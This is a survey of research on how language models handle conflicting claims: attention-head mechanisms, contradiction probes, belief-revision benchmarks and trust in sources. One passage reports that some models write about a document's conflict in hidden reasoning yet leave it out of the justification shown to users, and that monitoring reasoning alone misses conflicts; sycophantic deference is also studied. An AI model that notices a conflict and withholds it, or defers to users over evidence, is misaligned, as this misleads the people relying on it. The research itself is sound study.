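Researchers first studied context-memory conflicts, in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. These are easier to set up because one of the claims is in the prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia-1.4B prompts with false capitals, such as London for Poland. They measured how much each of the model's 384 attention heads added to the scores of "Warsaw" and "London". They called heads that favoured the learned answer *memory heads* and those that favoured the prompt's answer *in-context heads*.

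When Yu and colleagues multiplied the values of a single memory head by −0.7, which reversed and weakened its contribution, the model gave the prompt's false city 88% of the time and the learned one 4%. Pushing the model towards the learned answer was harder. They cautioned that the head might have other functions, and its weights suggested that it dealt with geography in particular.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how the two claims reach the end of the prompt by blocking the last token in GPT-2 XL from receiving information from chosen words. When the model had answered from memory, blocking the false capital made the learned answer more probable, while blocking the country's name in the false statement made it less probable. Both effects appeared in the middle and late layers. Jin and colleagues concluded that the conflict arises where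 memory heads and context heads add incompatible information to the same token's list.

Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of learned answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. In a test of inter-context conflict, where the prompt contained both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time, but apparently by copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it. A correct answer in such a case therefore doesn't show that the model used its stored knowledge.

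In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found that memory heads favour the learned answer mainly by lowering the rival answer's score, rather than by raising the learned answer's score. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the smallest version of GPT-2 completed with the false word 96% of the time. The heads that favoured "Apple" took their information from the word "Google" and reduced its score. When the researchers multiplied two of these heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

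### Heads that change roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that heads don't have fixed roles, which makes it harder for developers to make a model trust its memory or the prompt by turning a few heads up or down. In Gemma-2B, they picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the prompt made a false claim in one sentence. When they expanded the claim into a coherent paragraph, removing two of those heads made the prompt's answer less probable. For one of them, the effect of removal went from a rise of 13 percentage points to a fall of 17.

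Changes that help can also interfere with each other when combined. After a model read a misleading paragraph, the answer it had originally learned had a probability of only 3%. Li, Chen and Tong tried to restore that answer by changing some of the model's attention heads. Changing the most useful head raised the probability to 12%, and changing the best three raised it to 24%, but changing the best ten raised it to only 14%. They attribute this to the fact that a head's effect depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so an early change can alter what later heads do.

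Their own method allows for this by running the model twice, recording the outputs of selected heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. When Pham and colleagues tried it on contradictions within the weights, it flipped 48–78% of the answers about real subjects, more than the other head-level methods they tried.

The heads that favour facts seem to suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied statement is true. Ortu and colleagues' results could also mean that these heads detect false statements and suppress only those. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting a true statement in the prompt. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should have done no harm, but it made the models less likely to repeat the correct word. With a tenfold increase, GPT-2 gave the correct word less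 than 70% of the time. If a clinic strengthened these heads to protect its model from false notes in a prompt, the model would probably also ignore more of the correct ones.

Some of the apparent recall was copying too. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the correct answer was part of the subject's name, as "Microsoft" is in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the rest. Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads' roles varied by topic. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the prompt's false word when the answer was a place, and the true word when it was a language.

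A prompt's wording can affect the model's answers as much as the heads do. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, replaced the repeated sentence in Ortu and colleagues' prompts with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" This raised GPT-2's share of true answers from 5% to 50%, slightly more than strengthening the two heads had achieved with the original wording. The original prompts had evidently encouraged the model to finish a repeated sentence, so they poorly represent a doctor's question about a patient.

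The heads were also much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and newer model. Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head in it that strongly favoured the false word. Turning that head off, or strengthening two heads that favoured the true word, raised the share of true answers from 15% to just 22%. Either more heads contribute to the answer in this model, or the logit lens misses the important ones. Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies now sell.

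### Is the choice always made late?

The experiments support the idea that both claims can stay in the weights while only one appears in the answer. Changing a few late activations often brings back the losing claim, which would be hard to explain if training had erased it. A model can also keep traces of a fact that it no longer gives in answers. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), statements of such facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. A changed answer is therefore poor evidence that training or editing the weights has removed the old claim.

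It is less certain when the model selects between the claims. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to several families of models and found that the capital the model had learned and the false one in the prompt separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This is consistent with a late choice, but the logit lens shows only when the difference becomes readable. Earlier layers may already have weakened one of the claims.

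Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found early weakening of this kind in three models that accept both text and images and have 7 to 12 billion parameters. Normally, the MLPs in the early and middle layers add stored facts to the list for a name such as "Eiffel Tower", and later attention heads retrieve them. When the researchers blocked the name from receiving information from a false statement earlier in the prompt, the models shifted strongly towards the learned answer. Most of that shift disappeared when they also reset the MLPs' outputs to their values from an unblocked run. The false statement had therefore been overriding the learned answer partly by reducing recall before the later heads retrieved the facts.

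A model needs more layers to identify something from a picture than from its name, and by then the MLPs have already added the stored facts. Given a false statement about which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the learned answer 2% of the time when the question named the building and 83% when it showed a photograph. To test whether the delay caused this difference, Paraselli and colleagues copied the picture's activations from a later layer into the first. The models then followed the false statement much more often, in most cases nearly as often as they did with a name. However, the larger Gemma-3-27B treated names and photographs almost alike even without this change.

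## Do language models notice contradictions and report them?

Results so far suggest that language models are much better at identifying a contradiction when asked than at mentioning one unprompted. Suppose a doctor pastes both allergy notes into a prompt, asks what to prescribe, and gets the name of one drug. The doctor can't tell from this answer whether the model missed the contradiction or detected it and left it out. Researchers therefore test separately whether a contradiction changes a model's activations, whether the model can identify it when asked, and whether the model mentions it without being asked.

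### Contradictions in the activations

Yang and colleagues built a collection of 5,781 questions with conflicting evidence, covering their six types of conflict. About 70% came from existing datasets, and for the rest GPT-5 wrote opposing evidence or added dates. They made a consistent version of each question by removing the evidence that caused the conflict. They ran both versions through Llama-3.1-8B and trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on each layer's activations to tell them apart.

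They measured the probes by *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen conflicting prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. For most types of conflict the AUC rose above 0.85 in the middle and late layers, and the pattern was similar in a second model, GPT-OSS-20B. The models' answers were much worse than these figures would suggest:

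| Type of conflict | Best accuracy among seven models | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| change over time | 68.0% (GPT-5) | 19.5% |
| misinformation | 61.5% (GPT-5) | 27.5% |
| faulty inference | 44.3% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 24.8% |

The best of these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

A high AUC doesn't prove that the model registered a contradiction, because a probe could score well by detecting length or writing style. Removing evidence makes the consistent twin shorter, and in some cases the removed text was exactly the part GPT-5 had written. For news articles that disagree only in emphasis and choice of facts, the AUC stayed near chance even though those twins also contained fewer articles, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain the high scores. But the probes therefore failed on conflicts that a reader has to work out by comparing whole documents.

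In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) used better controls. They gave Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, two documents with different answers to one question, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year of Ireland's independence. They found about 156 units in the model's MLPs whose output indicated which document the answer would follow. This signal was stronger when the documents disagreed than when there was only one document. It was also stronger than when the second document copied or paraphrased the first, so the number of documents can't explain the difference. But the signal tracks the choice of a source, so it is only indirect evidence that the model represents the disagreement itself.

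The answers are poor even though the activations carry this information, partly because of the order of the evidence. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each piece of evidence contributed to an answer by measuring how much less probable the answer became without it. When several people or places shared a name, the first piece accounted for 69% of the contribution in Llama-3.1-8B, and whichever piece came first still contributed the most after they shuffled the order. They then shifted the model's activations towards the average of the activations that each piece produced by itself, which raised accuracy on changes over time from 19.5% to 38.7%.

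Document order also affects how models answer medical questions. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) gave models health questions with two long documents that contradicted each other. GPT-4o answered 94.5% correctly when the correct document came first and 81.1% when it came last. The prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", so the model had no way to report the disagreement.

### Asking the model to check

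In *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), models had to calculate a person's tax and, in a separate request, check whether the facts were complete and consistent. In one case, Alice earned $39,212 and filed her taxes separately from her husband. GPT-5 mini correctly calculated that she owed $6,621. When the researchers removed her income, it returned no figure, as the instructions required if the facts didn't determine the answer. When they added a sentence saying the couple filed jointly, it returned $6,621 again.

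This was typical of the four models that were accurate on ordinary cases:

| Request | Response to contradictory facts |
|---|---|
| calculate the tax | gave no figure in at most 15% of cases, and repeated the original answer in 63–76% |
| check the facts | reported a contradiction in 75–83% of cases |

So when asked to check, the models could identify most of the contradictions they had ignored when calculating. The comparison slightly favors the checking request, which hinted strongly at the problem by offering "contradiction" as one of three possible replies. The calculating request accepted only a number or a blank, so the models had no way to give a warning. Still, the checks raised fairly few false alarms. Withholding the answer whenever a check reported a contradiction reduced accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

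Blatant contradictions are even easier for models to notice. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether various sentences made sense. Overall, the models accepted sentences of the form "the gate is closed, but it isn't" least often.

### Mentioning a conflict unasked

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested whether models volunteer that a document contradicts what they know, which is called a context-memory conflict. To establish what the models knew, the researchers took difficult multiple-choice questions on health, psychology and economics, and kept 86 that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without any document. Another model then wrote a persuasive document for a wrong answer to each question.

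In one question, a young man has been stabbed in the chest. The correct treatment is to drain fluid from around his heart, but the document recommends draining the space around his lungs.

In the simpler of two experiments, which also used two older question sets, the models read the false document, chose an answer and justified it in two to four sentences. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. GPT-5.4 mentioned one most often, while Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro all did so much less often. In most of the datasets, the majority of responses adopted the document's false answer.

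The researchers also read the models' *reasoning traces*, the text a model writes before its answer, which chat programs often hide. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification meant for the user, so some of the conflicts they failed to report were ones they had already written down. Claude, by contrast, mentioned conflicts far more often in its justification than in its reasoning, so monitoring its reasoning alone would miss many of the conflicts it reports.

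Every model was more likely to keep the correct answer when its justification mentioned the conflict. Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict and adopted the false answer anyway, although the warning at least gives the user a reason to check.

The second experiment used realistic requests, such as using the document about the stab wound to expand personal study notes or to update an emergency department's treatment protocol. The models mentioned conflicts about equally often in both cases, although warnings matter more in the second. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the others, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task and was the most likely to correct the false claim.

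Plausibility made a much larger difference. The five models rated how well each document fitted established knowledge, and Luo and colleagues averaged the ratings. Nearly every response to the least plausible documents mentioned a conflict, but only about 25% of responses to the most plausible ones did. Users probably need the most help with plausible falsehoods, since they can spot absurd ones themselves.

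The models that took the test also rated the documents' plausibility, which makes the result harder to interpret. When models rate a document highly and don't report its error, they may have missed the error rather than recognised it and failed to disclose it. Some models also rated a document as fully plausible but objected to it when asked to use it. Asking a model directly whether a document is plausible is therefore not always a more sensitive test than asking it to use the document, although it was in the tax cases.

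Instructions to report conflicts help only partly, at least in small models. Assefa and Cho told Qwen 0.8B to describe any disagreement between its two documents before answering, and it did so in 35.3% of responses. In the model's activations, the choice of document was clearest at layer 13 while the model was writing its answer, and the decision to disclose the disagreement was clearest at layer 17 before it began. Adding or subtracting the layer-13 pattern changed which document the model followed. When they added the layer-17 pattern, along with another that discouraged one-sided answers, on 109 prompts where the model had ignored the instruction, it acknowledged the conflict in 46 of them.

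### Scoring an answer against opposed documents

Checking whether a long report treats its sources fairly is harder than checking one answer for a warning. Older measures often count a claim as supported if any document supports it, even if another contradicts it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that keeps the documents apart:

1. A language model splits the answer into short factual claims.
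2. It compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. The *count* score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
4. The *ratio* score takes, for each claim, the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict it, and averages the results.

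Lower scores are better. Suppose a clinic's model reads three notes and answers, "The patient is allergic to penicillin and has blood group O."

| Claim | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Conflict? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| allergic to penicillin | supports | contradicts | supports | yes | 1/3 |
| blood group O | irrelevant | irrelevant | supports | no | 0 |

The count score is 1/2 and the ratio score is 1/6. If the answer had been that the notes disagree about the allergy, both scores would be 0, because the method accepts partial support and would count all three notes as supporting that answer.

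The labels contain the information in Belnap's four values, since they show whether any source supports a claim and whether any contradicts it. They also show how many documents are on each side, which Belnap's values do not. But an outside program keeps this record, so the record gives no evidence of how the model that wrote the answer represents the conflict.

Liu and colleagues first tested whether the method could find known conflicts in 2,293 examples. It found 90% of them, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. They then had three models write reports from contradictory web pages on 100 contentious topics, with one of three instructions: a plain request, a request to hedge and consider all perspectives, or detailed rules for attributing claims and noting disagreements. The count score stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 throughout. With the detailed rules, it fell only from 0.513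 to 0.502 for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 0.539 to 0.558 for Qwen3-32B.

These scores may make the reports look worse than they are. A sentence like "one study found a benefit and another found none" is balanced, but the program may split it into two claims and count each as contradicted. Detailed rules about attribution encourage such sentences, which could explain Qwen's higher score.

The labels can also improve answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the researchers showed models the conflicts in their sources and let them answer again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points, though instructions to weigh the evidence carefully produced some of that gain without the labels. The method can also make answers worse because it gives every document equal weight. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing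 it. After the conflict check, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages supported that answer.

### Do networks represent anything like the four values?

Most probes for truth sort statements into true and false, so they have nowhere to put a statement the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class, *neither*. They used statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words:

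| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| true | The city of Mâcon is located in France. |
| false | Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina. |
| neither | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |

Staakess and Marbate are invented names, so no model should have learned anything about them.

The method trains a separate probe for each class. Earlier probes usually use only the activations at a statement's last token, but the information might be strongest elsewhere. This method searches all tokens for those that best distinguish the class, then trains the final probe on them. It then converts the three probes' scores into probabilities. It can also return a set of possible labels, calibrated to contain the right one at a chosen rate, so the set can include several labels when the classification is uncertain.

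Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, this method classified statements more accurately than the true-or-false probes or direct questioning did, and it also worked better on topics it hadn't trained on. The true-or-false probes often confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false, even after the researchers gave them a way to abstain. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Shifting activations along the new probe's "true" direction affected the probability of correct words more than that of random ones, so the direction has some influence on what the models write.

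The directions for true and false were not exact opposites. If they had been, evidence for a statement would automatically have counted as evidence against its denial, as in ordinary probability. Separate directions would in principle let a network mark a statement as both supported and opposed, much as the two marks in FDE do. The experiment did not test whether networks use them that way, because the data contained no statements with strong evidence on both sides.

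The definition of "neither" makes this gap worse. A statement is classed as "neither" if the model's knowledge gives too little support to both the statement and its denial, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list contested claims among the examples. Suppose the threshold for enough support is 0.8. A model that has read equally good evidence for and against the patient's allergy might give each side 0.5, which puts the claim in the same class as one about an invented city. A single credence of 0.5 also fails to distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

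*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) describes an exploratory experiment in which Gemma 3 4B classified 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. These labels don't match Belnap's either. "Underdetermined" also covered puzzles that more evidence wouldn't settle, such as whether a ship stays the same after someone replaces all its planks. The model chose the expected label for 55% of the statements and called half of the plain contradictions paradoxes. A probe separated coherent statements from all the others with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 0.79, compared with 0.54 for a classifier given only their length. However, the statements came from just 17 philosophical cases. Every coherent statement was also a control written to resemble one of the others, so the probe may have learned some other difference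 between the two groups.

No probe in these experiments separated "evidence both ways" from "no evidence". Yang and colleagues compared conflicting evidence with consistent evidence, and Assefa and Cho compared it with agreement or a single document. Behaviour gives a clearer sign of a difference. In the tax cases, the most accurate models gave the original answer in fewer than 2% of cases with a missing fact, but in most cases with a contradiction. This comparison is uneven, though, because the missing facts were amounts such as income, while the contradictory ones were categories such as filing status. A model can still calculate the tax if it picks one of two filing statuses, but not if the income is unknown.

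The people Pham and colleagues invented would allow a fairer test. Researchers could train a model on two conflicting biographies for some of them and one biography for others, and leave a third group out of the training data. They could then test whether a probe can distinguish people whose biographies disagree about which university they attended from people whose university the model was never given.

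## Do language models revise their answers rationally?

Suppose a doctor pastes the clinic's notes into a prompt and then adds that an allergy test has come back positive. The model should now recommend erythromycin, but it should still give the blood group as O. Its weights don't change during the conversation, so any revision must come from how it uses the prompt. In tests, models usually accept the new claim but are worse at working out what else should change. It is harder to tell whether they were right to accept the claim, because that depends on how reliable its source was, which most tests don't specify.

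### Testing models against AGM

*AGM-Bench* (2026) used 2,400 synthetic scenarios to test whether seven models satisfied five of the AGM postulates, the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for repeated revision, and a further requirement called Preservation. All seven mostly satisfied Success and Consistency, meaning that they usually accepted the new claim and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Over several revisions, they kept information that later messages had withdrawn and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, did better on single revisions, but their performance declined faster over a series of them.

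Some of these violations are odd, given what the postulates require. *AGM-Bench* describes Inclusion as minimal change, but Inclusion permits any answer when the new claim contradicts the old beliefs. A model can violate it only when nothing conflicts and it adds a belief that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the new claim together, which is a different mistake from changing too much.

The benchmark's Preservation requires unrelated beliefs to stay stable. In belief revision theory, Preservation usually means that an agent keeps all its old beliefs if the new claim is compatible with them, which follows from Vacuity. When the new claim conflicts with old beliefs, the AGM postulates don't protect the unrelated ones, though Parikh's additional requirement does. AGM therefore allows a model to forget the patient's blood group during such a revision, even though that mistake matters to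 a doctor.

The results are also a poor guide to current models, since o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025.

### Changing one premise

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, tested single revisions in more detail. A model read a set of premises and judged whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain. Dhanda then made one change and asked again. The change added support for the conclusion, added a fact that defeated it, removed a premise it depended on, or added something irrelevant. Dhanda distinguishes three failures:

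- *Inertia*: the model was right at first and the answer should change, but the model repeats it.
- *Over-flip*: the model was right at first and the answer should stay the same, but the model changes it.
- *Degenerate abstention*: the model looks stable only because it retreats to "uncertain".

| Model | Right before the change | Right after | Inertia | Over-flip | Answered "uncertain" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
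| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly every time Dhanda added support for a conclusion, and incorrectly every time Dhanda removed support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. A clinic's model with this weakness would recommend erythromycin after the clinic noted an allergy, then keep recommending it after the clinic withdrew the note.

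These models are very small, and each answered only 20 or 30 questions without being able to write out any reasoning, so the percentages are rough. The defeating facts also make it unclear which answer is right. In classical logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, so if the original premises proved the old answer, it still follows. Marking that answer wrong assumes that the newest statement takes priority over earlier ones, as AGM's Success postulate does.

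### Corrections over several turns

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, avoided this problem by using puzzles in which a program can calculate what the model should believe at every turn. In one type, the model has to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Suppose the candidates are that the numbers ascend, that they add up to more than 10, or that they span no more than 5:

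1. The prompt states that 2, 4, 9 fits the rule. These numbers span 7, so the third candidate is out.
2. It states that 9, 4, 2 does not fit. These add up to 15, so the second candidate is out and only "ascending" is left.
3. A correction states that 9, 4, 2 does fit after all. The model must drop "ascending" and bring back the rule about the sum.

The last step requires the original evidence, so a model that kept only its latest conclusion couldn't do it. Bob similarly needed his reasons for expecting Ms Smith's vote.

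In a pilot with 135 of these puzzles, padded with irrelevant text, GPT-5.2 made errors in 20% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 32% and Qwen3.5-Plus in 47%. The main experiment used smaller models, which allowed the researchers to try retraining them. These are the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B on the number puzzles:

| Failure | Unaided | Told how to track the evidence | Retrained on other number puzzles |
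|---|---|---|---|
| changes its answer when the new evidence is redundant | 47% | 49% | 6% |
| mishandles a correction | 60% | 69% | 8% |
| goes wrong only when the prompt includes irrelevant text | 84% | 81% | 19% |

The researchers ran each puzzle three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. If the runs failed independently, a 60% failure rate would mean the model mishandled about 26% of individual corrections. The retraining rewarded the model for how closely its list of surviving candidates matched the correct list. It also helped with puzzles about faulty circuits, which the model hadn't practised, reducing mishandled corrections from 63% to 21%. This suggests that the model revised poorly partly because it lacked training, rather than because of a fixed limit.

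Corrections may fail partly because the old statement normally stays in the conversation, whereas a clinic can delete a note from a belief base. *Lost with a Map* (2026) measured how much eight models' answers depended on the place where an old value first appeared in the conversation and the place where its replacement appeared. Right after the update, the replacement had more influence in all eight models. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old value.

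### Answers that contradict each other

A model can also fail to revise by giving answers that can't all be true. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling and access control, with several related questions about each, for *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. A program translated the model's answers into logic and checked whether they were consistent with each other and with the facts of the case. Only 46–56% of the sets of answers from five models answering unaided were consistent.

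The researchers then had the program respond to each conflict it found by identifying a group of incompatible answers, like the minimal conflicts in kernel contraction, and prompting the model to repair them. This raised the consistent share to 88–94%. Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question helped much less, because it treated the questions separately. Voting raised DeepSeek-R1's share from 56% to 63%, while checking and repair raised it to 94% at a little over half the cost.

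But the test counts a set as inconsistent if even one answer contradicts the case file, so a set can fail when its answers all agree with each other. Consistent answers can also be wrong. After the repairs, DeepSeek-R1 answered 85% of individual questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get five questions in a row right only 44% of the time, so about half the sets would be consistent but contain a mistake. The repair method tries changing the latest answer before earlier ones, so it can keep an early mistake and change a later correct answer.

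### What decides between the prompt and memory

In a context-memory conflict, the belief that needs revising is in the weights. Experiments on how readily models revise such beliefs seem to disagree. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time, while Jian Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that different experiments put models in different situations, and tested this with false statements about 450 subjects, mostly films, books and other creative works:

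| Situation | What mainly decides, on this account | Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false statement | GPT-5.5 followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model sees only the statement and the question | how coherent the document is | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| the model has already given its own answer | how well known the fact is | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| the instruction is to use only the document | the instruction | 100% | 100% |
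| the instruction is to use its own knowledge | the instruction | 7.6% | 6.1% |

The claim about coherence comes from comparing the older studies. Longpre and colleagues swapped names inside existing passages, which left clues that something was wrong, while Xie and colleagues used fluent new text. Jeripity Venkata didn't vary coherence directly.

For models that had already answered, Jeripity Venkata measured how well known a fact was by the monthly Wikipedia page views of its subject, and fitted this regression:

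log-odds of following the statement = *a* + *β* × log(page views + 1)

The estimates of *β* ranged from −0.38 to −0.50 across five models, so a tenfold increase in page views reduced the odds of following the false statement by roughly 58–69%. GPT-5.5 followed 94.6% of false statements about the least-viewed third of subjects and 71.0% about the most-viewed third. The paper's discussion mistakenly gives the higher figure for famous facts. The effect was much less certain for Gemini 2.5 Flash. How often people had edited the subject's Wikidata entry, a possible sign that the facts were unstable, made no difference.

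A rational agent would show roughly this pattern, since a model has better grounds for resisting a false statement on subjects that are better covered in its training data. But the regression doesn't control for whether the model could answer correctly without the document. Without it, the five models got only 40–62% of the questions right, so in many cases a model that followed the false statement had no correct answer to give up.

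The link with fame isn't universal either. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of their 31 models held on to the capitals of frequently mentioned countries more often, but the relationship disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Other influences were plainly irrational. Putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false capital and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers from 29% to 93%, whereas the same paragraph shifted some other models towards the true capital. Stating the false capital twice instead of once made every Pythia model follow it at least 85% of the time. The smallest Pythia model hardly changed its preference when the prompt stated that the capital was *not* London, as if mentioning London mattered more than what the sentence claimed about it.

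Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of expressing a false belief. They tested each model only on facts it answered correctly without a prompt, and counted it as persuaded only if it accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Across 16 models with up to 30 billion parameters, appeals to authority and formal language were more persuasive than average, while tentative wording and reports of someone else's belief were less persuasive. Those differences are reasonable. Emotional appeals and a tone suited to a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") also succeeded, which is harder to defend.

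Suppositions were also among the most persuasive forms, but this shouldn't count against the models. Someone who writes "suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks for the capital may well want the answer "London". A model can give that answer without changing its beliefs, and the same is true when it is told to use only the document.

### When is it rational to follow the prompt?

Whether a model should accept a claim depends on how sure it was beforehand and how reliable the source is. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in its answer to a yes-or-no question, and an independent source contradicts it. By Bayes's theorem, its credence should change as follows:

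| Credence before | How often the source is right | Credence after | Should it change its answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.68 | no |
| 0.95 | 99% | 0.16 | yes |
| 0.60 | 90% | 0.14 | yes |

If the source is wrong, a model that changes its answer makes the same visible mistake in all three cases, but it is being credulous only in the first. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) therefore argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that researchers should judge a revision by the support available when the model made it, rather than by whether the new answer was correct.

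Most of these experiments can't test models against that standard. Jeripity Venkata told models only that a "new source" disagreed, not how reliable it was. Du and colleagues planted only false claims, so a model that ignored all prompts would look ideal, even though it couldn't use a patient's latest test results.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, checked what each model could answer unaided, then gave it both true and false passages. GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers about events from before its training data ended and 92.0% of those about later events. It could rarely answer the questions about later events unaided, so trusting the passage was often its best option.

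They also found that an apparent safeguard made GPT-5.1 less accurate. When the prompt told it to check the passage's reliability but to answer from the passage, it adopted false answers about the earlier events 74.8% of the time, up from 42.7%. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. In a comparison on recent events, telling models to favour the passage increased false answers, while adding the check reduced them. The harm therefore seems to come from giving the passage priority over the model's knowledge. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and put the model's knowledge first recovered at least 82.5% of the correct answers that the safeguard had displaced, with almost no loss on true passages.

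That doesn't make "trust your own knowledge" a good rule everywhere. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) prove that a fixed rule can't be best in every setting. Let *f* be the share of documents that are right, and let a system score 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If the system ignores *f*, its average score is a straight line:

score = *f* × (score on right documents) + (1 − *f*) × (score on wrong documents)

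A system that always repeats the document scores 2*f* − 1, which is close to 1 when nearly all documents are right and close to −1 when few are. A system given *f* can adjust its policy, so it does at least as well at every value of *f*. Pham Van and Tran tested 13 existing methods by asking the same questions with right documents and with wrong ones, and none did well on both.

One of those methods, AdaCAD, gives the document more weight the more it changes the model's prediction. That change averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so a large change is a sign of conflict but doesn't indicate which side to believe. The researchers' own system did better by estimating how reliable each of the model's claims was and combining that estimate with *f*. However, they gave it the true value of *f*, which a clinic would have to estimate from past errors.

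### Do models take account of who is speaking?

Models can often identify the better source without letting it affect their answers. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, showed 13 models two conflicting reports along with each source's record of past accuracy. They then swapped the records and measured how much the models' choices changed:

| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
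|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

If the reports differ only in their sources' records, a rational model should choose the source with the better record, even if the difference is slight, so swapping the records should completely reverse its choices. GPT-6 Sol meets that standard. But whether reports came from independent evidence changed its choices by less than one point, compared with 70 points for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Sol may be making a mistake about copied reports, or the sources' records may already have settled most of its choices. Giving two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models an explicit principle for weighing evidence increased the effect of the sources' records by 39 and 47 points, so these models could use the records when told how.

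Shapira and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models also adopted a suggested answer more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. However, the models that gave in least to users also resisted better evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from sources described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions would have corrected a wrong answer, so some of Opus 5's resistance left its mistakes uncorrected. Instructions not to defer to users also made models less willing to accept good sources, which a benchmark that tests only false claims would reward.

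A fairer score would compare the size of each revision with what Bayes's theorem requires. *BASIL* (2025) proposes measures of this kind that don't need the correct answer, and finds that deferring to users increases a model's errors most when the model already revises too much. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares models with a Bayesian reasoner that trusts an unreliable source less from the start and abandons that source's claim as contrary observations come in. When a less reliable source stated the rate of an outcome, Qwen3-32B did both, Gemma-3-12B only trusted the source less, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither.

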